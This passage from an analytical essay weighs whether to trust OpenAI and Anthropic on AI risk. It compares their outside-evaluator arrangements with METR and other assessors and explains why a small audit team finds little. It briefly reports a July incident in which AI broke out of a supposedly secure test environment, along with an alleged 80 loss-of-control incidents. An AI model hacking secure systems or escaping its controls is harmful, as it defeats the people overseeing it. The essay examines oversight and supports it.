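On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators and give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

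The weeks since then have tested these promises. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies had tried to restrict what auditors could publish. Two days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. By then it had fired three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he calls Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety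 agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation, not yet tested in court, that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

Several people with inside knowledge became more distrustful, including Korbak and an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. They are not a random sample, because employences whose confidence held had no reason to announce it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who had attacked Altman's "gentle singularity", praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and welcomed the programme, but wrote that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also called some data that OpenAI released later an excellent sign. His opinion of the company rose in one respect and fell in another during the same month, so he was following the evidence, whether or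 not he weighed it correctly.

The developers also revised their confidence in their own systems, at least for a while. It is less clear whether they revised their belief that they are the right people to build them. None of them left the AI race, and the protector argument predicts that none would, however bad the news. A supporter could make the argument testable by naming, in advance, an incident serious enough to show that a supposedly careful developer had not been careful.

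### Other reasons to side with a developer

People may accept a developer's view of the risk for reasons other than faith, most obviously money. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are worth close to a trillion dollars on paper but still spend more cash than they take in, and must win more customers to justify those valuations. An investor or employee may play down a danger because admitting it would cost them money. If so, their public estimate of the risk should be lower than their private one, whereas a person with misplaced trust believes the low estimate and would bet on it.

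Expertise is another reason for trusting AI developers. Their engineers know things about their models that nobody outside the companies can know, so it would be silly to ignore them. Their knowledge deserves the most weight on questions they have tested, such as how often a model disobeys an instruction, and much less on whether their company should lead the world. We can also check their forecasts. An engineer who said in June that the test environment was secure, for example, was wrong by mid-July.

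Many people also rely on the developers because they see no alternative. A government without its own AI laboratory has to ask the companies what their systems can do, and a worker whose employer has bought a chatbot will use it whatever he thinks of its maker. People can use AI without trusting it. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. If people rely on developers because they lack a choice, we would expect them to use an independent source when offered one, and Anthropic's own survey suggests that they would.

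Among the American public, excessive distrust is a more likely error than excessive trust, and it can lead people to overestimate a risk. IPS Journal gives the example of genetically modified food, which only 27 per cent of Americans considered safe by 2020, compared with about 88 per cent of scientists in one survey. It attributes falling confidence in vaccines more to distrust of drug companies and regulators than to new evidence. Someone who dislikes Altman because of job losses may, for the same reason, think his models are more likely to kill everyone, even though job losses have little to do with that risk.

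A researcher would need to find people who treat a bad report as proof of danger and a good one as proof of a cover-up to show that distrust had gone too far. High worry alone isn't enough, because it can be justified. Three-quarters of Americans see a high risk that AI will hack secure systems, and AI did that in July. But there is no record of past cases to show whether the public's estimate of the chance of extinction is too high or too low.

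Trust in AI developers matters more among decision-makers, though, than the polls suggest. Falk objected that a few officials made decisions about nuclear weapons in secret, and decisions about AI also rest with a few executives, officials and investors. Public distrust of the companies does little to correct a minister who believes them. No published survey measures how much these decision-makers trust the developers.

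### Checks that don't require faith

Outsiders do not have to decide whether Altman or Amodei is sincere if someone independent can examine the systems. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's other two conditions, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The two developers' arrangements differ most on these last two conditions.

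| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff with company computers and office space | Teams from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Talking to employees | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, but can ask for others |
| Information the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
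| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, and METR can criticise them in public | Assessors publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |

The table makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say on what the investigators see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (via Boise State Public Radio) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the messages its employees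 send one another.

A small team can miss serious faults even with generous access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If a company's records contained ten serious faults, for example, a team with time to examine 30 per cent of them would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, but on average it would miss seven. If there were only one fault, the team would probably miss it. Finding faults is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a clean report from a small team is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

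The outside investigation of the July attack shows how limited such a check can be. Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. METR had already said, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it did not intend its work as an audit or as meaningful oversight, so people who transfer their faith from a developer to METR would be ignoring METR's own account of its role.

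A good outside report lets readers see what evidence it relies on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, lists the private evidence METR used. METR had read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on this material, so readers know which ones require trusting METR.

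Promises can also work as checks if outsiders can see when a company breaks them. Altman's promise of employee-like access was fairly good in this respect, perhaps by accident. Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, critics could compare the terms with what an employee has and point to the missing messages and the list of approved colleagues. Nothing stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge, but reporters could see the change by comparing the old and new versions. A promise of "robust" internal controls gives outsiders nothing to compare. A stricter promise would name the test a model must pass before training continues, the outsider who runs the test, and the deadline for publishing the result.
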